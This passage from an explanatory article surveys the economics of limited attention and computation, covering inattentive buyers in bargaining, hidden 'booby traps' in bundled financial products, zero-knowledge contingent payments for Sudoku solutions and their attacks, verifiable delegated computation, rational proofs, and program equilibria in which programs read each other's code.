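The seller has to take these odds into account. If she raises her price by a dollar, she gains p dollars on average, but the probability of a sale falls by p(1 − p)/k. The gain and the loss cancel at

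x = k/(1 − p)

and her expected profit is then x − k.

Suppose the good is worth either 50 or 150 dollars to the buyer, with equal probability, and k is 10 dollars. In equilibrium, he accepts 87.3 percent of offers on average. The seller asks 143.4 dollars for the better good, which leaves him 6.6 dollars if he accepts. He does so 93 percent of the time, so she earns 133.4 dollars on average. She would earn less, 131 dollars, if she asked the full 150, because he would accept only 87.3 percent of the time. At 200 dollars, he would accept about 4 percent of the time.

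For the worse good, the seller asks 54.4 dollars, which is 4.4 dollars more than it is worth, and the buyer accepts 82 percent of the time. He loses money on the worse good and gains on the better one, which he buys more often. After subtracting about 0.15 dollars for the cost of attention, he is on average 1.13 dollars better off than if he never bought anything.

The table gives the same calculation for other values of k. All amounts are in dollars, and the largest possible total gain is 100.

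| Price of attention, k | Asking price, worse good | Asking price, better good | Chance of a sale | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 150 | 100% | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 50.4 | 149.3 | 98.7% | 98.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 54.4 | 143.4 | 87.3% | 88.9 | 1.1 | 10.0 |
| 40 | 70.5 | 128.1 | 56.0% | 59.3 | 1.8 | 38.9 |
| 111 or more | – | – | 0% | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The buyer never does well in this example, but he does better than a fully attentive buyer would at every price of attention below about 111 dollars. The seller loses far more from the buyer's inattention than the buyer gains. Almost all of this loss comes from failed sales, each of which would have created a gain because the good costs the seller nothing.

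Some sales must fail, because if the buyer always accepted, he would have no reason to pay attention and the seller could charge whatever she liked. *Competing to Commit* (Cusumano, Fabbri and Pieroth, 2023) restates the exact limit from Ravid's analysis. Trade is possible only if k is below the value at which the average of e^(v/k − 1) equals 1, which is about 110.9 dollars here. If k is higher, the buyer would read so little of the offer that the seller would overcharge him, so he refuses every offer.

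### What happens as attention becomes cheap

With a single offer, the buyer's gain disappears as k falls to zero. In the example, the buyer's gain is roughly 0.14k for small k, and the seller's gain approaches the full 100 dollars.

Ravid's working paper shows a very different result when the seller can make a new offer after each refusal and the offers follow almost instantly. As the effort attention requires approaches zero, trade becomes efficient and the buyer's gain approaches half the difference between the average quality and the lowest quality. In the example this is (100 − 50)/2, or 25 dollars, which leaves the seller 75. If attention requires no effort at all, the buyer still gets nothing.

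The buyer gets so much because his impressions of the good are private information. When he refuses an offer, the seller infers that his impressions so far have been poor, so she is tempted to lower her price at once. He expects this, so he won't pay a high price at the start. The seller would like to commit to holding out, but she cannot when offers follow each other so quickly. If attention keeps a fixed positive cost, some delay remains no matter how quickly the offers come.

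### When inattention is only a loss

The advantage depends on the buyer being unsure of the quality. If he knows v and needs to attend only to the price, the seller asks for v and he accepts with probability 1 − k/v. With v = 150 and k = 10, she gains 140 dollars on average and he gains nothing, so his inattention reduces their total average gain by 10 dollars and benefits neither of them.

Giving the buyer information about the good can therefore hurt him. In the example, if he learned whether the good was worth 50 or 150 dollars, his average gain would fall from 1.13 dollars to zero and the seller's would rise from 88.9 to 90. Ravid proves a similar result for repeated offers, where revealing the quality also reduces the total gain because it increases delay.

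The outcome also depends on how the errors arise. In Ravid's model, the buyer chooses what to notice. In Wolitzky's *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* (2023), the responder sees each demand with some random error, and both sides know the size of the surplus. When there is only one demand, the proposer asks for the whole surplus and the responder gains nothing, however accurately he sees the demand. The proposer therefore bears the whole loss when they fail to agree. If the surplus is 1 and the errors are normally distributed, they agree 70 percent of the time when the variance is 0.5 and 38 percent when it is 1.

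The proposer would gain by asking for a penny less if she could show the responder that she had. Telling him does not help, because she would make the same claim if she had asked for more. Wolitzky suggests that demands the other side cannot see clearly may explain war between rational states in a way that Fearon's account does not, since neither side in this model has a hidden type.

Seeing the other side's demands poorly is again an advantage when the two sides take turns making demands. In the equilibria that Wolitzky considers most natural, a party gains if the other side sees its demands more clearly, and also if it sees the other side's demands less clearly. He gives the example of a firm whose skilled lawyers write clear contracts and whose busy chief executive is known not to study counteroffers closely. The other side then has less to gain from adjusting its demands in the hope of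 a better response. A firm that handled contracts poorly in general would not have this advantage, because its own offers would also be hard to read, which would hurt it.

The inattentive buyer's gain also depends on the seller being unable to make her offer easier to understand. In the example with k = 10, a seller who could make both quality and price obvious at no cost would raise her gain from 88.9 to 100 dollars, and the buyer would lose his small gain.

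A buyer who gains from inattention when facing one seller can lose from it when two sellers compete. Cusumano and colleagues add a second seller with an identical good. In the example, if the attention cost k is below about 36.5 dollars, the buyer always buys and attends only to the difference between the two prices. Each seller then makes a sale half the time, so the rule x = k/(1 − p) gives a price of 2k. With k = 10, both sellers charge 20 dollars for either quality, and the buyer gains 80 dollars on average. A fully attentive buyer would notice the slightest difference in price, so the sellers would undercut each other down to their cost of zero, and he would gain the whole 100 dollars. His inattention therefore costs him 20 dollars, whereas with one seller it earned him 1.13.

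## A financial product that the buyer cannot check

A buyer who reads every line of an offer may still be unable to work out what it is worth. *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak and colleagues, 2012) models a bank that sells thousands of financial products and publishes exactly what each one contains. The bank knows which of its loans are bad and can concentrate them in a few products. The buyer has all the data needed to rule this out but cannot feasibly do the calculation.

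### Lemons and their usual cure

The model builds on *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970), which showed how hidden quality can destroy a market. Suppose used cars are worth between 0 and 2,000 dollars to their owners, with every value equally likely, and 50% more to buyers. Only the owners know the quality. At a price of 1,000 dollars, only the owners of the worse half of the cars want to sell. Those cars are worth an average of 500 dollars to their owners and 750 to buyers, so nobody pays 1,000. At a lower price, the best of the remaining cars leave the market too, and the rest are again worth less to buyers on average than the price. No cars sell, although every trade would create a gain. If the owners knew as little as the buyers, they would all sell, and the gain would average 500 dollars per car.

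The owner of a good car can often solve this problem by showing repair records or offering a warranty. Banks have another remedy, which Arora and colleagues illustrate in a shorter 2011 version of their article. Suppose a bank has 100 mortgages, each of which pays 1 million dollars or defaults and pays nothing. The bank knows whether the default rate is 10 or 15 percent, and the buyer does not. The pool is worth 90 million dollars on average at the lower rate and 85 million at the higher one. The bank can sell a claim to the first 80 million that the pool pays and keep the rest. This senior claim loses money only if more than 20 mortgages default. If defaults are independent, the higher default rate reduces the claim's average value by only about 150,000 dollars, so not knowing the rate hardly matters to the buyer.

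A pool divided in this way is a collateralized debt obligation, or CDO. By a theorem of the economist Peter DeMarzo, a single large CDO almost eliminates the cost of the seller's private information. Arora and colleagues start from this theorem and ask what happens when the bank has too many loans for one pool.

### Hiding lemons among many products

Suppose a bank has 10,000 classes of loans, such as mortgages in one region to borrowers with similar credit scores. It builds 2,500 products, each from 400 loans, each from a different class. For simplicity, loans from good classes default half the time. Loans from 500 lemon classes always default, and only the bank knows which classes these are. Each product pays a fixed sum unless more than 230 of its loans default. The bank keeps whatever the loans earn beyond what it owes the buyer.

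Without lemons, about 3 of the 2,500 products would fail. If the bank assigns the loans at random, each product contains about 20 lemons and about 50 products fail. If the bank instead puts 100 lemons into each of 250 products and spreads the others over the rest, nearly all of those 250 fail, and the total rises to about 260. The lemons then cost the buyer about 10 percent of the products' value, compared with 2 percent under random assignment and 5 percent if it had bought the loans directly.

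The number of defaults among 400 good loans usually stays within 20 of its average, so a few dozen extra lemons can turn a product that almost always pays into one that almost never does. Arora and colleagues call the group of tampered products a booby trap.

The published data form a bipartite graph, a diagram with one dot for each product, one dot for each class, and a line wherever a product contains a loan from a class. The tampering creates a dense subgraph, with about 25,000 lines between the 250 tampered products and the 500 lemon classes instead of the roughly 5,000 expected from random assignment. Computer scientists call such a subgraph "planted" because someone has added it to an otherwise random graph.

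A buyer with unlimited computation could check, for every possible set of 500 classes, whether any group of 250 products contains too many loans from that set. If none did, the buyer could rule out a trap without knowing which classes were lemons. But the number of possible sets has about 860 digits.

Faster tests can catch some traps, including this one. Two tampered products share about 30 classes on average, while two ordinary products share about 16, so a computer could find the trap by comparing products in pairs. Arora and colleagues describe this test and several more powerful ones, then identify a range of larger graphs and subtler traps for which every test they know of fails. They assume that within this range, no algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the graph can reliably tell a random graph from one with a planted trap.

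With N classes, M products and D loans in each, they calculate how much the lemons cost the buyer. Relative to the cost of buying the loans directly, and leaving out constant factors, the results are

unlimited buyer: N/(M√D)

bounded buyer: √(N/M)

In the example's proportions, these are 0.2 and 2, so the products cut the first buyer's loss to a fifth and double the second's. These all-or-nothing products are less common than CDOs with a senior claim, for which the formulas are N/(MD) and √(N/(MD)), or 0.01 and 0.1. The trap then makes the loss ten times as large, but even a bounded buyer loses only a tenth of what the lemons would cost it in a direct purchase. So in this model, derivatives do not amplify the lemons problem for ordinary senior claims. The amplification is strongest for all-or-nothing products built from other such products, where a bounded buyer can lose nearly everything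 and an unlimited one almost nothing.

### Why more disclosure does not help

Akerlof's buyers lack a fact about each car, but the buyer here, like the weaker party in Benthall and Chuang's counting game, already has the data. Receiving it again would not help. The bank's one remaining secret is which classes are lemons. If it named them truthfully, the buyer could count the lemons in each product within seconds, but a bank that has planted a trap has no reason to do so.

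An honest bank cannot easily prove its honesty either. Anyone who finds a trap can prove it exists by pointing to it, but computer scientists know of no short proof that a graph contains no traps. Some other computations come with proofs that a party with less computing power can check.

A warranty that pays if a trap is found works only if someone can find it. In the example, the buyer could find the trap afterwards because every loan in a lemon class defaults. Suppose instead that default rates range from 20 to 80 percent in good classes and from 50 to 80 percent in lemon classes. Half of the good classes then look like lemons even after the default rates are known. Arora and colleagues argue that the buyer may then be unable to find the trap even afterwards, although they do not prove this from their main assumption. If so, the bank could blame its buyers' losses on bad luck.

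### Lower bids and lost trades

A bounded buyer cannot tell which portfolios contain traps, so it has to lower its bid for all of them. Suppose an honest portfolio is worth 100 million dollars to the buyer and a trapped one 70 million, and that banks value each at 10 percent less because they need cash. If half of the portfolios contain traps, the buyer will pay at most 85 million. An honest bank values its portfolio at 90 million and refuses. Only trapped portfolios remain, and the price falls to 70 million or less. Honest banks will refuse to sell whenever more than a third of the portfolios contain traps, and each sale lost this way would have created a surplus of 10 million.

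A bank can try to signal quality by keeping part of what it offers, since keeping a bad product is costly. Arora and colleagues adapt DeMarzo's formula for this kind of signal. In their example, a bank's loans would be worth 100 million dollars without lemons but are worth 90 million. The buyer knows only that they are worth between 80 and 100 million. The bank values assets at 10 percent less than cash, so it could gain 9 million by selling all the loans at their true value. The table converts their percentages to dollars at this scale and adds the share sold, which follows from the same formula.

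| What the bank sells | Value of what it offers | Share it sells | Bank's gain | Gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The loans themselves | 90 | 31% | 2.8 | 6.2 |
| One CDO containing all the loans | 80 | 100% | 8.0 | 1.0 |
| Many products, to an unlimited buyer | 76 | 88% | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Many products, to a bounded buyer | 80 | 6% | 0.5 | 8.5 |

The unlimited buyer can check for traps and knows that the products are worth between 75 and 76 million. The bounded buyer has to allow for anything from 60 to 80 million. A bank whose products are worth 60 million values them at only 54 million itself, so it gains 6 million by selling them all for 60 million. It would gain 26q million by selling a share q at a price based on 80 million. A bank with products worth 80 million must therefore sell less than about 23 percent of them, or the weaker bank would gain by imitating it. It must also prevent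 imitation by banks with products of every value in between, which reduces the share to 6 percent.

The buyer pays a fair price for whatever it buys in this equilibrium, so its limited computing power costs the bank nearly the whole surplus. The size of the loss depends on the assumed ranges, which Arora and colleagues chose for illustration. They also value the products at the top of each range, although the bank has an average number of lemons. Valuing them at the midpoints gives losses of 1.9 and 7.5 million. The bank still does worse selling the products to a bounded buyer than selling the loans directly.

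### Real products and the hardness assumption

The assumption about planted subgraphs is stronger than the usual belief that some problems have no fast solution. *The Computational Hardness of Pricing Compound Options* (Braverman and Pasricha, 2014) showed that pricing options on other options can be intractable, but such results concern the hardest cases. Arora and colleagues need typical cases to be hard. In support, they note that a proposed encryption scheme was based on a related assumption, and that the best algorithms known in 2012 did not refute their own assumption. They concede that better algorithms would reduce the losses they calculate.

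Their results also describe what happens as markets grow, which they acknowledge makes comparison with actual products difficult. They expect most of the effects to show up with thousands of products, but the trap in the example above, which has 2,500 products, is easy to find. Real banks try to diversify their pools and do not assign loans at random. A mortgage also does not usually appear in several products, although the model still makes sense if several products contain similar mortgages.

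Other features of real markets make traps easier to hide. Buyers often cannot see everything a bank has sold. According to Arora and colleagues, rating agencies relied on simple simulations that might miss even a trap that a fast algorithm could find. A bank may therefore be able to fool a buyer even if the hardness assumption is false.

There is no direct evidence that any bank planted such a trap, though the theory suggests that one would be hard to find. The 2011 article mentions an allegation by the US Securities and Exchange Commission that Goldman Sachs worked with a short-seller to pick particularly bad mortgages for a product called Abacus. The buyers did not know how the mortgages had been selected. If the allegation is true, their problem was a missing fact, which disclosure could have supplied, rather than a pattern too hard to compute.

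### Bundles that resist tampering

If the buyer cannot check an arbitrary graph, a regulator could prescribe one that is known to be safe. Zuckerman (2010) developed this idea in *Certifiably Pseudorandom Financial Derivatives*. The seller still decides where each asset goes in the graph, but the buyer can easily confirm that the products follow the prescribed graph. A seller might also adopt the graph voluntarily to attract buyers.

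Zuckerman uses expander graphs, which spread any small set of assets over almost as many different products as possible. Suppose each asset goes into 10 products, so 20 lemons fill 200 places. If any 20 assets always reach at least 190 different products, at least 180 of those products contain exactly one of them. The seller can choose which products these are, but can hardly concentrate the lemons. Moving the lemons can change the total value of the senior claims by at most 20 times the average difference in value between a good asset and a lemon. Without the expander property, the bound is 200 times that difference. The lemons still reduce the value of the products, but the seller gains little by choosing where to put them.

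The method has several requirements:

- The number of lemons multiplied by the number of products each asset goes into must be smaller than the total number of products.
- In any state of the economy, a good asset must be at least as likely as a lemon to reach any given payoff. Zuckerman has a weaker result without this condition.
- The joint behaviour of the assets in a product may depend only on how many of them are lemons. This allows a recession to hurt all assets together, but not good assets with different risk profiles.

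The bank in the example above would not meet the first condition. Each of its classes appears in 100 of the 2,500 products, so the method could handle at most 24 lemon classes, not 500. Zuckerman also leaves open the case of CDOs built from other CDOs, where Arora and colleagues found some of the largest losses.

Most random graphs are excellent expanders, but nobody knows how to certify an arbitrary one efficiently, so Zuckerman uses graphs with a known construction. The formulas in his main theorem give a useful guarantee only for very large families of products. With a million products, they improve on the trivial bound for at most one lemon. A public lottery to assign the assets would be simpler and almost always fair, provided the seller could not rerun it. Zuckerman warns that if the assignment depended on the time of day, for example, a seller could try many times and keep the most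 profitable result.

### Too much scrutiny before signing

A buyer could also protect itself by doing more analysis. Tirole (2008), in *Cognition and Incomplete Contracts*, shows that parties may do too much. In his model, a buyer and a seller can sign a standard contract that may turn out not to suit the buyer. Before signing, either can put effort into looking for flaws. Once one party describes a flaw, the other understands it too, so the party that found it cannot charge for the information.

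Suppose a flaw would cost the buyer 40 dollars, and the seller could fix it after signing for 10. The parties would renegotiate. With equal bargaining power, the buyer would pay the seller 25 dollars, which covers the 10-dollar fix and half of the 30-dollar gain. If they had found the flaw before signing, they could have written the right contract and saved the 10 dollars.

The seller expects to profit from flaws and therefore offers the standard contract at a discount. If 20 percent of signed standard contracts have a flaw, the discount is 4 dollars. A buyer who finds the flaw in time gives up the discount but avoids the payment of 25, for a gain of 21. Only 10 dollars of that gain is a saving for the two parties together, and the other 11 come from the seller, so the buyer has a reason to spend more on lawyers than the search is worth to the two of them combined. If 80 percent of the contracts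 had a flaw, the discount would be 16 dollars and the buyer would gain only 9 by finding it. That is slightly less than the joint saving, so the buyer would have a reason to spend too little.

A buyer offered the standard contract also has reason to be suspicious, because the seller may have thought it through, found a flaw and kept quiet in order to profit later. Tirole finds that each party tends to look for problems that would hurt itself, and that competition among sellers need not reduce the total effort put into thinking. Parties who expect to deal with each other again write less complete contracts and put less effort into them.

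Searching a bank's portfolio for a booby trap raises a similar problem. The trap mostly moves money from the buyer to the bank, so part of the buyer's effort to find it only protects the buyer's share. The search creates a joint gain when it allows an honest bank to sell. A prescribed graph could allow the same sale with much less work, because the buyer would only have to compare the bank's list of products with the official one.

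## Paying for the solution to a puzzle

The solution to a Sudoku is hard to find but easy to check. Unlike the bank's buyer, a buyer who can't solve the puzzle can therefore quickly tell whether someone else has. In February 2016 the programmer Gregory Maxwell bought the solution to a 16-by-16 Sudoku for 0.10 bitcoin from Sean Bowe, who worked on the digital currency Zcash. Maxwell wrote in Bitcoin Core's *zero knowledge contingent payments announcement* (2016) that with this method neither party had to trust the other or an arbitrator.

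### Who moves first

Suppose a buyer values a solution at 10 dollars, and the seller has already found it and has no other use for it. They agree on a price of 5 dollars. If the seller sends the solution first, the buyer can keep the money. If the buyer pays first, the seller has no need to deliver, and the buyer cannot be sure the seller has a solution. Strangers who foresee this will not trade, even though both would accept the price, and they lose the 10 dollars of value the trade would have created.

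Computer scientists call this the fair exchange problem. Cleve showed that two parties cannot solve it alone if either may cheat, as Campanelli, Gennaro and colleagues note in *Zero-Knowledge Contingent Payments Revisited* (2017). The traditional remedy is a trusted arbiter. Bitcoin can replace the arbiter because a payment can carry a condition. The computers that maintain the blockchain, the public record of payments, then release the money only to someone who meets it.

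The simplest condition for payment would be that the seller publishes a valid solution. Ethereum, a currency with a richer programming language than Bitcoin's, allows this in principle, but complicated checks are expensive and everyone can read the published solution. Bitcoin's language cannot express the rules of Sudoku, but it can check a hash, a fixed-length number that a function such as SHA256 computes from any input. Computing a hash is quick, but nobody knows a feasible way to recover an unpredictable input from it. Maxwell's idea, first set out in 2011 on the Bitcoin Wiki's *Zero Knowledge Contingent Payment* page, was to sell the input to a hash instead of the solution.

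### How the sale works

1. The buyer writes a program that checks whether a grid solves the puzzle.
2. The seller solves the puzzle, encrypts the solution with a random key, and computes the hash of the key.
3. The seller sends the encrypted solution and the hash. With them comes a proof that the buyer's program would accept the encrypted grid, and that the hash belongs to the key that decrypts it.
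4. The buyer checks the proof and locks the payment. The seller can collect it only by publishing the key and adding a signature. If 100 blocks pass first, about 17 hours at Bitcoin's usual pace, the buyer can take the money back.
5. The seller publishes the key and collects the money. The buyer reads the key from the blockchain and decrypts the solution.

Once the buyer has locked the money, the seller gets 5 dollars by publishing the key and nothing by withholding it. The signature stops a third party from copying the key on its way to the blockchain and claiming the payment. The time limit protects the buyer, but *Fairly Compensated Distributed Information Retrieval and Augmentation for AI Agents* (2026), which uses the same kind of lock for AI agents that buy documents, warns that a buyer could set the lock to expire within seconds, before the seller can collect.

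The proof in step 3 has to convince the buyer that the seller has a solution without revealing it. This can be done with paper envelopes. The seller secretly replaces each number with another according to a random code, and seals every cell of the coded grid in an envelope. The buyer then opens either one row, column or box, or all the cells given as clues in the puzzle. A row, column or box should contain 16 different numbers, and the clues should match the puzzle under a single code. Either way, the buyer sees only randomly coded numbers. If the seller has no solution, at least one of the 49 possible checks must fail. After 500 rounds, each with a new code, the chance that a cheating seller goes undetected is below 1 in 10,000.

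Bowe used a more compact kind of proof that needs no such exchange of questions. It took about 20 seconds to produce on a laptop and a few milliseconds to check.

The puzzle itself is also much harder to solve than to check. A program can check a completed 16-by-16 grid in roughly a thousand simple steps, by comparing it with the clues and confirming that each of the 48 rows, columns and boxes contains every number once. If 150 cells are empty, the number of ways to fill them has 181 digits. A good solver rules out most of these without trying them, but Sudoku in general is NP-complete, like the delivery firms' routing problem.

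### What a buyer could learn without paying

Bowe's proofs, called zk-SNARKs, rely on parameters that someone has to generate honestly. A dishonest seller who generated them could forge a proof, so Maxwell had the buyer generate them and considered this requirement "no real limitation". On the day of the sale, another developer asked whether the person who generated the parameters could extract information from a proof. Maxwell (2016), in *The first successful Zero-Knowledge Contingent Payment*, replied that the secrecy was information-theoretic, meaning that no amount of computing could break it.

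This is not true if the buyer chooses the parameters dishonestly, as Campanelli and colleagues demonstrated with working code. For each cell, the proof system stores a separate yes-or-no value for every number the cell might contain. If the parameters are chosen honestly, the proof blends all these values. A dishonest buyer sets almost all the parameters to zero but keeps those attached to one value, such as whether the top left cell is a 7, and the proof then reveals that value. Bowe's program tested each proof before sending it, which defeated one version of the attack, but another version passed the test. In a 9-by-9 puzzle, the buyer learns the exact number in a cell with probability at least 1/9, and a wrong guess still rules out a number.

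Revealing a single cell of the solution can weaken the seller's position. If that cell gave the buyer a 30 percent chance of finishing the puzzle alone, the most the buyer would pay for the solution would fall from 10 dollars to 7.

Princeton CITP's *Breaking, fixing, and extending zero-knowledge contingent payments* (2017), a blog post about the attack, stresses that Maxwell's original idea is sound and that only the version with a buyer's setup fails. Repairing that version was harder than it first seemed. Campanelli and colleagues preferred a new protocol in which the seller makes a few quick checks of the parameters. Fuchsbauer (2019), in *WI is Not Enough*, broke it and compared the options:

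| Version | Approximate running time | Can the buyer cheat? |
|---|---|---|
| Original sale | 1 minute | Yes |
| New protocol with quick checks | 2 minutes | Yes |
| Seller checks all the parameters | Over 1 hour | No known way |
| Buyer and seller generate the parameters together | Over 3 hours | No known way |

The new protocol relied on a weaker kind of secrecy, under which proofs of the same statement look alike whichever valid secret the seller used. This guarantees little when only one secret is possible, since even a proof that included the solution would qualify. Fuchsbauer also showed that the quick checks do not guarantee even this weaker property. A buyer can alter one parameter so that the proof is valid only if a chosen value is zero, and then learn the value by seeing whether the proof passes.

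In Electric Coin Company's *Pay-to-sudoku Revisited*, Bowe recommended joint generation of the parameters as the most secure remedy. Campanelli and colleagues point out that two parties can reuse parameters they have generated together. Over a hundred puzzles, three hours of preparation comes to less than two minutes per puzzle.

### When the proof is the product

Sometimes the buyer wants only to know that something is true. A customer of a storage company may want evidence that the company still has all of his files. If the company first proves that it has such evidence, the customer has learned what he wanted to know and need not pay. Similarly, a software firm that offers a reward for finding bugs may delay a release just from learning that a serious bug exists.

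Campanelli and colleagues tried to solve this problem with two hash functions whose outputs look alike. The seller makes a hash with SHA256 if they have the evidence, and with the other function if they don't. The buyer can't tell which function the seller used, and locks a payment that only a SHA256 input can release. The seller can therefore collect only if the evidence exists, and the buyer learns whether it exists by seeing whether the seller collects. Fuchsbauer found that this design has the same weakness, so a buyer may learn the answer from the proof without paying. The design therefore also needs the stronger form of secrecy, whose checks take a lot of computation.

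### Checking a long calculation

A client can check a Sudoku solution directly, but often can't check the result of a long calculation that way. If a server reports that a trillion steps ended in the number 17, the client can't tell from the number alone whether it is right. In *Delegating Computation* (2017), the full version of a 2008 paper, Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum show how a weak client can question a strong server and confirm the result with far less work than the calculation took. In this method, called an interactive proof, the client asks random questions that a server with a wrong result is unlikely to answer consistently.

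A simple example of a random check is verifying the product of two large tables of numbers. Multiplying two tables that each have 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns takes a billion multiplications by the ordinary method. To check a claimed product, the client can choose a random column of zeros and ones, multiply it by the second table and then by the first, and compare the result with the claimed product times the same column. This takes 3 million multiplications and catches a wrong product at least half the time.

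The method of Goldwasser and colleagues covers a much wider range of calculations. Suppose a calculation has n inputs and S elementary steps, and would finish in d rounds if a machine did as many steps as possible at once. Then, provided that the calculation follows a sufficiently regular pattern,

server's time: polynomial in S

client's time: n × a polynomial in d and log S

For a trillion steps, log S is only about 40, so the client saves a lot of computation if d is small. If each step has to wait for the one before, d is close to S and the client saves none. A correct result always passes, and a wrong one passes with probability at most one half, however powerful the server is. Twenty independent repetitions reduce that probability to less than one in a million.

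The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is interested in this kind of inequality between a principal, who delegates a task, and the agent who carries it out. Its research agenda, *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, suggests studying cases where both have limited computing power but the principal has much less, such as a proof system in which the party checking the proof is more constrained than the party producing it. The wider concern is that people may find it hard to judge the safety of AI models much more capable than themselves.

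### Payments that reward the true answer

Azar and Micali (2012), in *Rational Proofs*, do not check the solver's answer. They assume that the solver wants only to maximize its expected payment, and they design the payment so that the true answer maximizes it. Their main example is counting how many settings of a formula's yes-or-no variables make the formula true, which is infeasible by brute force for a hundred variables.

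Take the formula "x, and also y or z". Its three variables have eight possible settings, and three of them make it true. The solver reports a count, and q is that count divided by 8. The buyer then picks one setting at random, tests the formula on it, and pays

2 − 2(b − q)² dollars

where b is 1 if the formula is true for that setting and 0 if it is false. This is the Brier score, a rule for rewarding honest forecasts, with a constant added so that the payment is never negative.

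| Reported count | Payment if true | Payment if false | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 1.250 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 1.88 | 1.500 |
| 3 (correct) | 1.22 | 1.72 | 1.531 |
| 4 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.500 |
| 8 | 2.00 | 0 | 0.750 |

If p is the true fraction, the expected payment is 2 − 2p(1 − p) − 2(q − p)², which is largest when q = p. The buyer tests only one setting and never finds out whether the count was right. The solver sends a single number and does no work beyond counting. Azar and Micali prove that one such message is enough for every problem in a large class of counting problems, many of which are thought to have no ordinary proof that short.

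But the incentive to be exact can be tiny. With three variables, an error of one costs the solver about 3 cents. With 30 variables, it costs less than two billionths of a billionth of a dollar. A solver who tested 1,000 random settings and reported an estimate would lose at most a twentieth of a cent on average, so it would count exactly only if the extra computing cost less than that. Azar and Micali's solver has unlimited computing power, so this cost does not arise in their model. The solver must also have no outside interest in the answer. In the small example, anyone who offered it 79 cents to report 8 would outbid the reward for honesty. An interactive proof would still protect the buyer, because it does not depend on the solver's motives.

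### Conditions and prices

Maxwell's protocol ensures only that the buyer's program accepts what the seller delivers. If the program tests the rows, columns and boxes but doesn't check that the grid matches the puzzle's clues, the seller can deliver any valid completed Sudoku grid and collect the money. Nobody may be able to write a program that adequately tests whether a translation is good or an opinion is honest.

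The Bitcoin Core announcement mentions an alternative for such goods, Peter Todd's "paypub" protocol of 2014. The buyer inspects a random sample of the material, and the seller has to unlock the rest to collect the payment. This lets a person judge the quality, but it works only for large collections, and some cheating is still possible. If 100 of 1,000 pages are worthless, a buyer who inspects ten will see none of the worthless ones about 35 percent of the time.

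None of these methods determines the price. According to *Decentralized Fair Exchange with Advertising* (2025), the seller in a contingent payment usually states a price and shows a preview, and the exchange begins only after the buyer agrees. In the first example, the protocol works equally well at $1 or $9. Buyers and sellers who hide their reservation prices can still fail to agree, as in the double auction. Azar and Micali's method doesn't fix the size of the payments either, because the true answer still earns the most if every payment is multiplied by ten.

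The order of the steps can also weaken the seller's position. Suppose the solution is worth 10 dollars to the buyer and costs the seller 6 dollars of work to find, and they agree in advance on a price of 8. When the proof arrives, the seller has done the work but the buyer has not yet locked any money, so the buyer can offer less. If they bargain again and split the 10 dollars evenly, the price falls to 5 and the seller loses 1 dollar. A seller who expects this will not start on the puzzle. Locking the money before the proof arrives would stop the buyer from renegotiating, but the seller could then encrypt an empty grid, publish the key and collect the 8 dollars.

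## Programs that commit after reading each other's code

The lock on the Sudoku payment is a simple conditional commitment, because the payment goes through only if the seller publishes the key. Computer programs that can read each other's source code can make much more complex ones. Suppose A and B each submit a program to bargain over 100 dollars. Each program reads the other's code and then demands a share. If the demands add up to 100 dollars or less, each party gets what its program demanded. Otherwise both get nothing.

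### Matching the code exactly

In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium, a pair of programs such that neither party would gain by submitting a different one. He applied the idea to the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) gives a version in which each player loses 1 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the other loses 3. Defecting is better whatever the other player does, so both defect.

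Now suppose each player submits a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. The two copies cooperate. If one player submits anything else, the other player's program defects and the player who switched loses at least 2, so neither has a reason to switch.

A similar program can divide the 100 dollars by demanding 50 if the other program is identical and 100 if it is not. But a program that demands 90 when it acts for A and 10 when it acts for B would be just as stable. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, note that many models of commitment lead to a folk theorem, which says that any possible outcome can be an equilibrium if it gives each party at least what that party could guarantee itself alone. Neither A nor B can guarantee itself anything here, so every division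 qualifies, and the parties still have to choose one even though reading the code lets them rely on a deal.

Exact matching is also fragile. If one program has an extra space or a renamed variable, the two programs refuse each other, even if both would have split the money evenly. The parties therefore have to agree on the exact text in advance.

### Simulation and proof

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (Di Giovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes a more robust method that Caspar Oesterheld published in 2019. With a small probability, his program cooperates unconditionally. Otherwise, it simulates how the other program would respond to it and copies that response.

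When two such programs meet, each simulates the other, which simulates the first, and so on. This chain would never end if the programs didn't sometimes cooperate unconditionally. If they do so with a probability of 5 percent, the chain stops after 20 levels on average and goes beyond 100 levels less than 1 percent of the time. The last program in the chain cooperates, and each earlier one copies it, so both parties cooperate. They would also cooperate with differently written programs that cooperate with them.

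A program that always defects escapes punishment 5 percent of the time, but it still loses 1.90 on average, more than the 1 it would lose by cooperating.

A party with a slow computer may have to accept more exploitation. If it can run only ten levels, a 5 percent chance of stopping at each level is too low, because the chain will run past ten levels 60 percent of the time. Raising the chance of stopping to 30 percent in both programs reduces that figure to about 3 percent. A defector then loses only 1.40 on average, which is still worse than cooperating.

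With three parties, each program has to simulate two others, so new simulations can start faster than old ones stop. If each simulation independently has a 5 percent chance of stopping, the whole process finishes only about 5 percent of the time. Di Giovanni and Clifton solve this by giving all simulations at the same depth a shared random number, so that they stop together.

Andrew Critch (2019) analysed programs that look for proofs instead. Such a program cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof, up to a fixed length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise it defects. Critch showed that two of these programs cooperate with each other if their length limits are high enough. The proof extends Löb's theorem, a result in logic, to proofs of limited length. The theorem says that if a system can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true", then it can prove the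 statement itself. This condition holds for the statement "both programs cooperate", because both programs would act on a proof of it. Unlike a program that sometimes cooperates unconditionally, these programs never cooperate with a defector.

The weaker party's computing limit can decide the outcome for both. If A's program runs out of steps before it finds a proof, it defects. B's program then cannot prove that A's will cooperate, however much computing power B has, because A's will defect.

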